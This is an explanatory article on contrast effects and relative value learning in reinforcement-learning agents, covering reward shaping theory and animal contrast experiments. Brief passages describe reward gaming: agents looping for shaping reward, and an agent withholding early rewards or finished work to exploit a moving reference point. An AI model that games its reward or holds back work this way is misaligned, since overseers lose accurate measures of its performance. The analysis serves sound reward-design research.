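# Contrast effects and distorted valuation of outcomes in reinforcement-learning agents

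## What a contrast effect is and where comparison enters a learning agent

In psychology, a contrast effect is a shift in the judged value of an outcome away from the value of what preceded or accompanied it. The same outcome can seem poor after a better one and good after a worse one. Researchers have studied such effects in animals since at least 1928, when, according to *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality*, Elliott found that rats switched from bran mash to sunflower seeds ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received seeds. Contrast also matters in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent may be a program or a robot, and researchers use the same equations to describe animals and people. An agent chooses according to the values it has stored for outcomes, so a comparison that changes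 those values can change its preferences.

The opposite shift is assimilation, or anchoring, in which a judgement moves towards a previous value. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* cites a large set of results from the "Idol" television contests, where singers who followed a weak contestant tended to receive poorer evaluations than singers who followed a strong one. The direction of the shift can depend on whether the judge thinks two performers are alike. Gymnastics judges' scores moved towards the previous gymnast's score when the judges believed the two gymnasts shared a nationality, and away from it when they believed the nationalities differed.

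Both shifts can occur in one series of judgements. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, had women students rate the attractiveness of male faces, one after another, from 1 to 8. They took the average rating from a separate group as each face's own value and fitted this equation to the ratings of each of 25 participants:

R_t = β₀ + β₁S_t + β₂R_{t−1} + β₃S_{t−1} + ε

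Here R_t is the current rating and S_t is the value of the current face, while R_{t−1} and S_{t−1} are the same quantities for the previous face. The standardized coefficient on the previous face's value averaged −0.11, a contrast effect, and the coefficient on the previous rating averaged +0.21, an assimilation effect. The coefficient on the current face's value was 0.52. Attractive faces usually get high ratings, so the two biases partly cancel, and an analyst who looks only at the order of the faces may underestimate both.

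An agent may compare an option with others available now or with options it met in earlier episodes. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, 2025) calls the first the immediate context and the second the temporal context. Below, an option's context is the set of options or outcomes among which the agent learned its value.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

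The standard vocabulary, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives it, starts with an agent in a state: its current situation, such as a position in a maze. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward r, a single number for how good or bad the result was. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

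r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count toward the return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 now and another 10 at the next step give a return of 19. A policy is the rule, often probabilistic, by which the agent picks an action in each state.

Many algorithms also keep a value estimate, a stored prediction of the return that follows a state, V(s), or an action taken in a state, Q(s, a). When a reward arrives, the agent subtracts its estimate from it. The result, r − Q, is the prediction error, and the agent uses it to correct the estimate:

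Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each new reward changes the estimate. In tasks with several steps, the error also includes the estimated value of the next state, s′, discounted by γ, and becomes r + γV(s′) − V(s). Experiments on relative valuation often use "bandit" tasks, which are choices between slot machines that pay out immediately, so the error doesn't need the next-state term.

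### A comparison that corrects itself

The prediction error is itself a comparison between an outcome and an expectation, and it might seem that every agent of this kind must suffer from contrast. It need not. Suppose that an option pays 10 every time and that α is 0.5. One agent has received 20 from this option in the past and starts with an estimate of 20. Another has received 4 and starts with an estimate of 4. The first payment of 10 produces an error of −10 in one agent and +6 in the other, so the same 10 lowers one estimate and raises the other. The estimates then run as follows:

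- from 20: 15, 12.5, 11.25, …
- from 4: 7, 8.5, 9.25, …

After n rewards of 10, the estimate is 10 + (1 − α)ⁿ(Q₀ − 10), where Q₀ is the starting estimate. After ten rewards, both agents' estimates are within 0.01 of 10. Until then, the stored value is still biased towards the old reward, so it shows assimilation, even though the error signal looks like contrast.

The formula applies only if the agent keeps choosing the option. An agent that starts with an estimate of 4 and has an alternative worth 6 may never try the option often enough to learn that its reward is 10. More experience with the option corrects this failure to explore.

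More experience does not repair an agent that stores something other than the reward. Let it subtract a reference point m, the level against which it compares a reward, before it updates:

Q ← Q + α(r − m − Q)

The learning rule is unchanged, but the estimate now converges to r − m instead of the correct value, r. A steady reward of 10 ends up with a stored value of −10 if m stays at 20, and +6 if m stays at 4. If m follows the agent's recent rewards, the stored value changes again as m catches up.

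Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change greedy choices, because the highest-valued action stays the same. *Relative Value Learning* (2026), which proposes training agents directly on differences in value, calls the absolute scale "behaviorally meaningless" for this reason. For example, if an agent subtracts 20 from every value, an option worth 12 still ranks above an option worth 10. But if it subtracts different numbers from options that it must later choose between, it can choose the worse one.

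### Four options in two pairs

The reversal occurs, for example, in an agent that learns about four options in two fixed pairs. One pair has options worth 15 and 18, and the other has options worth 21 and 24. The agent sees both rewards in a pair and subtracts their mean from each.

| Reward | Learned beside | Mean of the pair | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18 | 16.5 | −1.5 |
| 18 | 15 | 16.5 | +1.5 |
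| 21 | 24 | 22.5 | −1.5 |
| 24 | 21 | 22.5 | +1.5 |

The rewards in the first column are absolute values, measured on the same scale in all situations. The stored values are relative values, which measure how good each option is within its own context. The agent chooses the larger reward within each original pair, 18 over 15 and 24 over 21. When offered 18 against 21, a new pair, it takes 18 and gets 3 less than it could have. It is indifferent between 18 and 24, and between 15 and 21, although the better option in each pair is worth 6 more.

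The four rewards come from the experimental design in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), which has eight options with average payoffs from 15 to 36 dollars. The idea of subtracting a context value comes from *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015). The RELATIVE model in that paper continually estimates the context's value, V(s), from the average outcome of both options, and updates each option's value, Q, with the error r − V(s) − Q. The ABSOLUTE model leaves out V(s) and is the ordinary rule given above.

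Other reference points give the same ranking. In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, the relative learner learns from the difference between the two outcomes on each trial, which for these pairs would be −3, +3, −3 and +3. Range adaptation rescales each outcome using the lowest and highest outcomes in its context, which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1. All three methods discard the information that one pair is richer than the other.

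A learner can also subtract only part of the pair's mean, which leaves some information about absolute reward. *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats* (Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards as encoded in both absolute and relative terms. Suppose the agent subtracts a fraction w of the mean, which is 16.5 for the pair containing the 18 and 22.5 for the pair containing the 21. It stores 18 − 16.5w for the first option and 21 − 22.5w for the second, so it prefers the 18 only if 6w is greater than 3, or w is above one half. Below one half, comparison narrows the gap between the two options without reversing it. An agent can therefore pass a test on 18 against 21 and still fail when the two rewards are closer together.

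Storing values relative to their context can be useful. Hunter and Daw (2021) argue in *Context-sensitive valuation and learning* that the brain's goal is to pick the best of several options, and that adjusting values to the context can make these choices more accurate when there is noise or computation is demanding. The benefit is easy to see in learning from punishment. In a task used by Palminteri and colleagues, some pairs of options cost the participant either 50 cents or nothing, for an average loss of 25 cents. A learner that stores absolute values records an avoided loss as 0, which provides little reinforcement. Measured against the average of −25, the same outcome counts as +25. The drawback appears when the agent meets options outside the context in which it learned them.

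### Where the comparison enters

The stored values in the table can come from the agent's own encoding of outcomes, from the reward function or the normalization of rewards in training, or from the evaluator. The evaluator is the person or AI system whose ratings or choices supply the reward or measure the agent. An observer who sees only that the agent picks 18 over 21 cannot tell which source produced the choice.

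In outcome encoding, the environment gives a reward of 21 and the agent itself converts it to −1.5. Researchers usually explain the behaviour of animals and people in such tasks this way. Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats*, a summary of the experiment by Ferguson and colleagues, gives the example that people tend to prefer the best dish of a mediocre meal to a disappointing dish of similar quality in an outstanding meal. In the experiment, humans and rats both overvalued options that had been the best in their original context, and the model that best fitted their choices measures each outcome against the average reward in its context.

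A designer can also build the comparison into the reward before the agent receives it. A reward function might give a bonus for improving on the last result, or a penalty for falling short of an expectation. Some training algorithms normalize rewards, for instance by subtracting the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. If the resulting reward is −1.5, an agent with the plain rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q) encodes −1.5 accurately. The subtraction can change the agent's preferences only if the agent has to choose across groups.

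Encoding and reward are harder to separate in living creatures, because nobody can observe the reward directly. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* gives the example of a customer who happily orders chocolate ice cream, then learns that the cart also sells pistachio, which the customer prefers, and enjoys the order less. This can be described as a distorted record of an unchanged reward or equally, as the paper proposes, as a case where the comparison is part of the reward the person experiences. Under the second description, the learner has not misjudged its own rewards, though it may still earn less money.

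When a person evaluates the agent, the comparison happens outside the agent. Someone who has just watched an excellent attempt may score the next one too low, and the agent then learns that score. In the study by Huang and colleagues, students rating faces gave the previous face about a fifth of the weight of the current one, with the opposite sign. If someone rated the four options that way, seeing 15 just before 18 and 24 just before 21, the lead of 21 over 18 would shrink from 3 to about 1.2 but not reverse. This rough estimate leaves out the pull towards the previous rating, which works in the other direction, and people who rate agents may not behave like students who rate faces. Still, it suggests that contrast of this strength would mostly upset close decisions.

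Each of these routes needs a different check. If the problem is in the agent's encoding, the reward log shows 21 for the option that the agent turns down. If the reward function is comparative, the log shows −1.5, but the record of what happened in the environment is unaffected. If the contrast comes from an evaluator, the only record is the scores, and the only way to detect it is to have the same outcome scored again in a different order or by a judge who has not seen the other outcomes.

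### Reading preferences from choices

Researchers commonly treat an agent's value estimates as its preferences. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), for example, describes an agent as preferring the states it estimates to have higher value. A large model may not have value estimates, and if it does, they can seldom be inspected, so an outsider infers them from its choices. If the agent takes an option worth 18 over one worth 21, the outsider may conclude that it dislikes something about the second option or that it does not care about reward.

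Both conclusions would be wrong for the agent in the table. If the same agent trains with 18 and 21 as a pair, it stores −1.5 for the 18 and +1.5 for the 21, and prefers the 21. The outcomes and the learning rule are unchanged, so the first choice reflected which options the agent had met together.

Choices within the training pairs cannot show whether an agent learned absolute or relative values, because both kinds of learner take 18 over 15 and 24 over 21. A transfer test can distinguish them by having the agent choose, without feedback, between options it learned in different contexts. In a study by Hayes and colleagues, a language model first made 20 choices within four fixed pairs and saw the outcomes of both options each time. It then chose once from each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight options. The test gives no feedback because seeing new outcomes for 18 and 21 side by side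 would create a new context and could overwrite the preference being measured.

Stored values can make preferences harder to infer from choices, even without a contrast effect. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) studies an algorithm that tries to infer a person's reward function from their choices between two short stretches of behaviour. Each choice reflects both the rewards within each stretch and the person's estimate of how good its final state is. In simulations that multiplied those estimates by 2, 4 and 8, the algorithm learned the reward function more slowly as the estimates grew. Offering only stretches that end in the same state cancelled the estimates and sped up learning. This would not help with 18 and 21, where the two choices can lead to the same final state and the distortion is in the stored value of the outcome itself. There the experimenter has to vary the context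 in which the agent learns each option.

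## When a reward measured against a reference point changes what an agent prefers

Suppose that a designer subtracts a reference point b from every reward, so that the agent receives r − b and learns accurately from it. Whether the agent's preferences change depends mainly on how b moves and whether the task ends. The worked numbers and the derivations for a moving reference below are original calculations. The theorem behind them comes from research on reward shaping, which adds rewards to a task to speed up learning.

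### A constant reference

In a task that never ends, subtracting the same b from every reward lowers the return of every policy by

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

With b = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, every policy loses 90, so the agent ranks the policies as before.

This argument fails if the agent can end the episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Suppose an agent that does not discount later rewards can either stay for ten steps, with a reward of 1 at each, or take an exit that gives a reward of 5 on the first step and ends the episode. Staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 5, so the agent stays. Subtracting b = 0.9 from each reward makes staying worth 1 and leaving worth 4.1, so the agent leaves. Because b is subtracted ten times if the agent stays and once if it leaves, its choice flips when 10 − 10b falls below 5 − b, which happens when b exceeds 5/9, or about 0.56.

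A negative b adds a bonus at every step, which has the opposite effect. If the exit gave a reward of 12, the agent should leave, but a bonus of 1 per step makes leaving worth 13 and staying worth 20. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions generated by language models, describes repeated bonuses as a problem in tasks that end, because they can favour longer episodes.

The designer can restore the original choice by continuing to subtract 0.9 after the exit until ten steps have passed. Leaving then gives 4.1 − 8.1 = −4 and staying gives 1, a difference of 5, as in the original task. Baselines in policy-gradient training don't cause this problem, because they are used to calculate updates and don't change the task's reward.

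### Potential-based shaping

The theorem needed for a moving reference point arose from a problem with rewarding progress. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), which presents the 1999 paper of that name by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives the example of a bicycle on a row of positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2, and a move back still gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and without discounting it can collect more reward by repeating this loop than by reaching the goal.

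In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had this problem in a more complicated task. They rewarded their agent for driving towards a goal and did not penalize it for driving away. It circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The remedy is to charge as much for retreat as the agent earns for progress. In Klassen's example, the positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and each move adds the change in potential to the reward. A move back then pays −1 − 3 = −4. The loop costs the agent 2, just as it did before the designer added anything. With discounting, the added reward is

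F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Adding a reward of this form is potential-based shaping. Over T steps, the potential added at the end of one step cancels against the potential subtracted at the start of the next, and the discounted sum of the added rewards is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless task, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy that starts in s₀ then loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). Single steps around a loop may still produce a positive shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

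The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell is that shaping of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Klassen's proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action by its reward and the value of the next state. The result is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the value with shaping and Q the value without it. All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The identity holds for the values of any policy, including bad ones, so the whole ranking of policies survives.

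The theorem applies to a Markov decision process, a task in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. It also needs conditions on how the task ends:

- In an endless task, γ must be below 1 and the potential must stay within fixed limits.
- In a task with episodes, the potential left over at the end must not depend on what the agent did. Designers usually set it to zero in every terminal state.
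- Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state from which the agent can earn nothing more.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the potential must be zero at the end. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to do this. Subtracting a constant reference b from every reward fits the shaping formula if Φ equals b/(1 − γ) in every state, since γΦ − Φ is then −b. In a task with an exit, this potential remains at the end, so subtracting a constant can change whether the agent prefers to stay or leave.

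Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse result that, without assumptions about the environment's transitions and rewards, no other kind of added reward is certain to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor and shifting it by a constant. Extending the guarantee is easy to get wrong. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting any reward function into a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites a 2022 demonstration by Behboudian and colleagues that this conversion can change the optimal policy.

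### A reference that follows reward

Now let the reference move towards each reward the agent receives:

b′ = b + η(r − b)

The rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the reference follows. At η = 1 the reference is simply the last reward, and at η = 0 it never moves. Define

D = 1 − γ(1 − η) and Φ(b) = b/D

The shaping term for a step on which the reference goes from b to b′ is then

γΦ(b′) − Φ(b) = [γ(1 − η)b + γηr − b]/D = (γη/D)r − b

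The last step uses the fact that γ(1 − η) − 1 equals −D. Solving for −b, adding r to both sides and using D − γη = 1 − γ gives

r − b = [(1 − γ)/D]r + γΦ(b′) − Φ(b)

The reward measured against a moving reference is therefore the original reward times a positive constant, plus a potential-based shaping term. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant does not change the ranking of policies, and neither does the shaping term if the theorem's conditions hold. The reference is a weighted average of its starting value and past rewards, so it stays bounded if the rewards do. So in an endless task with γ below 1, an agent that observes b and takes the whole future into account ranks policies the same way under r − b as under r.

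Here b counts as part of the state. The function Φ stays fixed while its input b changes, so the original theorem is enough. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change during training, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends it to potentials that depend on the history of states the agent has visited.

The weight on r can be very small. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, D is 0.109 and the weight is 0.01/0.109, or about 0.092. An extra unit of reward raises the reference by 0.1, which lowers the next reference-adjusted reward by 0.1, the one after by 0.09, and so on. The discounted sum of these losses is about 0.908, so the extra unit adds only about 0.092 to the agent's discounted return.

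This shrinkage makes no difference if everything the agent values is measured against the same reference. It matters if the agent also faces a penalty that does not adapt, such as a fixed penalty for using energy. Suppose an action adds 5 to the reward on every step and incurs an energy penalty of 1. The action is worth taking because it yields a net gain of 4 per step. But measured against the moving reference, the extra reward counts for only 0.46, so the agent doesn't take it. The table gives the extra reward needed to outweigh a penalty of 1 at γ = 0.99.

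| Rate η | Weight on reward | Extra reward needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The agent refuses because the designer has changed the weight of reward relative to energy, though an observer might conclude that the agent dislikes using energy or cares little about the task. Multiplying r − b by D/(1 − γ) before subtracting the energy penalty would restore the original weighting.

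The shaping term influences the agent while it is learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose value estimates start at the potentials. The reference therefore acts partly like a different starting estimate, which more experience corrects. According to Bahrpeyma, the two learners behave identically only if adding the same number to every action's value in a state leaves their choices unchanged, and the result need not hold for large neural networks.

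### Rising rewards in a finite episode

Without discounting, the weight (1 − γ)/D is zero. Only the shaping term is left, and since D then equals η, the total over an episode is

(final b − initial b)/η

The agent's score depends entirely on how high the reference is when the episode ends. With η = 0.5 and a reference that starts at 0, three streams of reward compare as follows:

| Rewards | Total reward | Rewards minus reference | Score |
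|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 0, 0, 20 | 20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 20, 0, 0 | 20 | 20, −10, −5 | 5 |

The agent prefers the first stream to the second, although the second pays 10 more. It also ranks the first far above the third, which pays the same total in the opposite order. In an episode of T steps, a reward at step t has weight (1 − η)ᵀ⁻ᵗ, so these three steps have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Earlier rewards count for less because they raise the reference for every later step, whereas no step follows the last reward.

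An agent that understands this can gain by keeping its early rewards low. It would give up a reward of 20 on the first step, which adds only 5 to its score, in exchange for 6 on the last step. It could also hold back finished work and deliver it all at the end. But it would not refuse a reward without getting something in return, because every weight is positive. Turning down the first 10 in the steady stream leaves rewards of 0, 10 and 10, which lowers the score from 17.5 to 15.

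An agent can score higher by refusing a large reward outright if each reward is measured against the highest one so far. Suppose the reference starts at 0 and the agent can earn 10 on the first step and 5 on each of the next two. If it takes the 10, its rewards relative to the reference are 10, −5 and −5, for a total of 0. If it refuses the 10, they are 0, 5 and 0, for a total of 5.

Economists have studied a similar incentive in production planning. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses enterprises whose current performance partly determines their future targets. A manager must weigh the higher reward for doing well now against the harder targets that will follow.

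In an endless task, later penalties cancel this advantage. If the streams 0, 0, 20 and 10, 10, 10 are both followed by zeros forever, the agent keeps receiving −b while the reference falls back toward zero. At γ = 0.99 and η = 0.5, the first stream is then worth 0.39 and the second 0.59, which is the correct order. In an episodic task, the episode ends before the agent receives these penalties. An agent that sums only the next three reference-adjusted rewards makes the same mistake in an endless task, because it ignores the penalties after that.

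Long discounted episodes come close to the endless case. The leftover term is γᵀΦ(b_T), and with γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000. For shorter episodes, the designer can subtract γΦ(b_T) from the last reward the agent receives, which is equivalent to setting the final potential to zero. The total is then the sum of the discounted rewards, multiplied by the small positive weight, plus a constant.

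Without discounting, the same correction, subtracting (final b)/η from the score, leaves only −(initial b)/η, which is 0 for all three streams in the table. The agent then has no reason to prefer any of them unless the designer adds back some of the original reward.

### Rewards that depend on history

A reward measured against past rewards depends on more than the present state, unless that state records the reference point, b. An agent may earn a raw reward of 10 at the same position in an unchanged maze on two visits but receive different relative rewards because b changed between them.

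Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove illustrate the general problem in *Rewarding Behaviors* with the example of a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. A state that records only the delivery does not determine the reward. Standard methods for finding a good policy fail in such a task because they assign one value to each state and compute it from the values of the states that follow. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) adds that a learner that doesn't recognize that its reward depends on history will behave suboptimally.

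The usual fix is to add the relevant history to the state. For the coffee robot, this could be a note that a request is waiting. Recording the full history would take a lot of resources. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives a bound that grows as (states + actions) to the power of the history's length. With ten states and four actions, the bound for a history of only five steps is 14⁵, or about 540,000. The paper avoids this problem in its own setting by tracking one number per objective. A moving-average reference also needs only one number, since b and the latest reward are enough to calculate b′.

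If the agent cannot observe the reference point b, it can learn the wrong ranking even of options that give their rewards immediately. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 12 and option B always gives 10. The agent has mostly met A after good periods, when b was 15, and B after poor ones, when b was 5. It stores about 12 − 15 = −3 for A and about 10 − 5 = +5 for B, so it chooses B when offered both. An agent that observes b can add it back and recover 12 and 10. An agent that cannot observe b would still rank the options correctly if it had tried both equally often at each level of b, because the average amount subtracted would then be the same for both.

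Adding the reference point b to the state makes the reward a function of the state again, so standard learning methods apply, but it does not change which streams of reward score highest. In the three-step episode, an agent that observes b still prefers 0, 0, 20 to 10, 10, 10, and it can learn to hold back early rewards more reliably than an agent that cannot observe b.

A designer might calculate the reference b from the agent's own value estimates, not just a running average. Because those estimates change as the agent learns, the state would then have to include the learner itself. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for this much larger process does not imply that the agent keeps the optimal policies of the original task. Errors can also arise in the many training systems that store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them again later. If the designer recalculates the potential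 at the end of a stored step from newer data but leaves the one at its start unchanged, the terms no longer cancel as the theorem requires.

### A separate reference for each context

The protection also fails if each context has its own reference, which moves only while the agent is in that context. Take two contexts with references b₁ and b₂, both with the same rate η, and let the potential be the sum of the two, (b₁ + b₂)/D. On a step in the first context, the same algebra as before gives

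r − b₁ = [(1 − γ)/D](r + b₂) + a shaping term

The agent therefore ranks policies as if each context's reward had the other context's reference point added to it, giving r + b₂ in the first context and r + b₁ in the second.

Suppose the first context always gives a reward of 20, the second always gives 10, and the references have settled at those levels. The agent then acts as if it received 20 + 10 in the first context and 10 + 20 in the second. Subtracting the reference directly from the reward also makes the contexts equal, with 0 in both. Either way, the agent has no reason to prefer the context with the higher reward, and it would stay in the other one to avoid even a slight penalty for moving.

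The agent made the earlier mistake of taking 18 over 21 because each pair of options had its own mean as the reference. A shared reference would also have prevented this. If both pairs use the mean of all four rewards, 19.5, the agent stores the 18 as −1.5 and the 21 as +1.5, and chooses correctly.

### Rescaling that is not linear

The derivation for a moving reference also depends on the agent receiving the whole difference r − b. Suppose instead that it receives +1 for any reward above the reference and −1 for any reward below it, with b fixed at 10. A safe option always gives a reward of 11. A risky option gives 9 with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1, for an average of 13.1. The risky option has the higher average r − b, at 3.1 against 1. Under the new rule, the risky option averages −0.8 and the safe option averages +1, so the agent chooses the option with the lower average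 reward.

Range adaptation, which divides rewards by their spread in each context, can also change preferences. If one context offers 10 or 11 and another offers 10 or 20, the gains of 1 and 10 both become 1, so an agent that can get only one of them has no reason to prefer the larger.

Rewarding improvement without penalizing decline can lead an agent to get worse and recover repeatedly, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles. Suppose the reference b is the previous reward, starting at 0, and the agent receives r − b when this is positive and nothing otherwise, where r is the current reward. Over 20 steps, a steady reward of 10 totals 200 in the original task but scores only 10 under this rule, all of it on the first step. Alternating between 0 and 10 totals 100 in the original task and scores 100 under this rule, because every return to 10 counts as new progress. If declines were penalized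 in full, both sequences would score 10.

A designer can keep an agent from gaining by alternating between low and high rewards by rewarding each new record only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* makes a similar point about one-time milestone bonuses, which avoid repeated accumulation but can still change which course of action the agent prefers. If the reference is the highest reward so far and declines aren't penalized, the agent's score is its best reward minus the starting reference. With a starting reference of 0, the agent prefers rewards of 0, 0, 20, which score 20, to 10, 10, 10, which score 10, even though the second sequence has the larger total.

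## Contrast between successive rewards in animals

Psychologists usually test for contrast in animals by changing a reward after training. In 1928 Tinklepaugh trained monkeys with fruit and then gave them lettuce, a reward they would normally work for. The monkeys often refused to eat it, according to Zentall's *A Within-trial Contrast Effect and its Implications for Several Social Psychological Phenomena* (2005).

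Crespi (1942) studied the effect more systematically by training rats to run down an alley for food. Rats that switched from a large amount to a small amount ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small amount. Rats that switched from small to large ran faster than rats that had always received the large amount. Crespi named these the depression and elation effects, as Di Lollo and Lumsden (1962) note in *The Crespi Effect*. Researchers now call them negative and positive successive contrast.

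Both results depend on the unshifted control group. Any rat that learns from its rewards should slow down when it starts getting less food. But under the ordinary learning rule, its estimate of the reward falls toward the new value and never drops below it. If a rat's speed rises with its estimate, it should slow to the control rats' speed but no further. Crespi's rats ran slower than the controls, which this rule cannot explain.

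Some animals behave as the rule predicts. In *Effect of reward downshift on the behaviour and physiology of chickens*, hens switched to a less preferred food became slower to reach it over a few trials, but no slower than control hens that had received that food throughout. They also ate less from the first trial after the switch, but again no less than the controls. Starlings in an earlier experiment cut their eating just as quickly, but they ate less than their controls. Papini points out in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates* that most of the dependable evidence comes from mammals, particularly rats.

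Honeybees also show negative contrast, interrupting their feeding when they move from a rich feeder to a poorer one. Couvillon and Bitterman (1984) trained honeybees alternately on two targets, one with 50% sucrose and the other with 20%. A few minutes after a last visit to the 20% target, each bee met one of the two targets, which now both held 20%. The bees' reaction depended on which target they met, so they had attached an expectation to each target rather than just comparing the solution with their last meal.

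*Negative Incentive Contrast Induces Economic Choice Behavior by Bumble Bees* tested whether the reaction to a reduced reward helps bees make good foraging decisions. Bumblebees first fed from blue artificial flowers with either 50% or 20% sucrose. They then chose between blue flowers and yellow ones that were less, equally or more profitable. All the flowers now contained 20% sucrose, so bees that had fed on 50% could go elsewhere when their reward fell. According to the paper's title, contrast did lead to economic choices.

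### Why negative contrast is easier to find

Researchers find undershoots more reliably than overshoots. *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants*, which reports both kinds, gives three possible reasons:

- An animal that earns a large reward may already be performing near its physical limit, so it can't run much faster.
- Animals may be reluctant to eat an unfamiliar food, even a better one.
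- Any change from the training conditions can weaken a trained response, which psychologists call generalization decrement.

Generalization decrement makes negative contrast look larger and positive contrast look smaller. Suppose contrast changes a rat's speed by 10 units in either direction, and the unfamiliarity of the new reward slows it by 6. The rat then runs 16 units slower than its controls after a drop in reward, but only 4 units faster after a rise.

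Capaldi proposed in 1972 that generalization decrement could explain negative contrast without the animal comparing rewards. Zentall gives two reasons to doubt this. Rats still show contrast after repeated shifts between large and small rewards, when neither is new to them. Generalization decrement also predicts that a rat will slow down when its reward improves, but several experiments found that rats sped up.

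Spence argued in 1956 that, in tests of positive contrast, rats might run faster after a reward increase simply because they had had more practice by then. A control group with the same total amount of practice addresses this objection. Experimenters have found positive contrast more readily with longer runways and a constant delay before the reward.

### The animal's state when it learned

The same food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a fed one. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli (2008) trained pigeons to peck one colour on days when they were hungry and another on days when they were less hungry. When the pigeons could choose between the colours, they preferred the one they had pecked when hungrier, whether or not they were hungry during the test. Kacelnik and colleagues found similar effects in starlings and grasshoppers, as Zentall reports in *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows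 Greater Effort*.

Aw, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2011) suggest that animals value an option by how much it improved their condition when they took it. For example, suppose a portion of food is worth 10 to a hungry bird and 4 to a fed one. If a bird learns about one source when hungry and another when fed, it stores a value of 10 for the first and 4 for the second, although both give one portion. If the second source gave two portions, worth 8 to the fed bird, the bird would still choose the first and get half as much food.

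The bird accurately estimates how much it benefited. Its mistake is comparing benefits from different states without accounting for those states, much like the agent described earlier that cannot observe its reference point.

### Rewards that follow effort or delay

Effort just before a reward may have a similar effect to hunger. In an experiment by Clement, Feltus, Kaiser and Zentall (2000), pigeons began each trial by pecking a white key. On half the trials, one peck replaced it with red and yellow keys, and choosing red earned food. On the other half, 20 pecks were needed to replace it with green and blue keys, and choosing green earned the same food. The colours varied between birds.

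After long training, the pigeons could choose between red and green. On 69.3% of trials, they chose the colour that had followed 20 pecks. This preference did not depend on whether the test trial began with no pecks, one peck or 20. They also preferred the unrewarded colour that had followed 20 pecks to the unrewarded colour that had followed one.

An ordinary value-learning agent would be indifferent between red and green, because the value of a state depends only on what follows it and the pecks come before the colours appear. Zentall calls the pigeons' preference within-trial contrast and explains it with a model in which pecking lowers the animal's condition and food raises it. The value of the food, or of a colour that signals it, is the size of the improvement. For example, if one peck leaves the pigeon at −0.2, 20 pecks leave it at −4, and food brings it to +10 in either case, the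 improvements are 10.2 and 14.

Other experiments support the idea that the effort changes a stored value:

- Kacelnik and Marsh (2002) had starlings fly the length of their cage 4 times for one colour and 16 times for another. When neither colour required any flying, 83% of the birds preferred the one that had taken 16 flights.
- Friedrich and Zentall (2004) required one peck for food from a pigeon's preferred feeder and 30 for the same food from its other feeder. Preference for the other feeder rose by 20.5%, compared with 0.5% in a control group that had both requirements equally often at each feeder.
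- Johnson and Gallagher (2011) found that mice preferred glucose to polycose, another sugar. When polycose cost 15 lever presses instead of one, the mice came to prefer it.

The mouse result is especially informative because the two rewards differed and the extra effort reversed an existing preference between them. In the colour experiments, the extra effort only had to create a preference where there was none.

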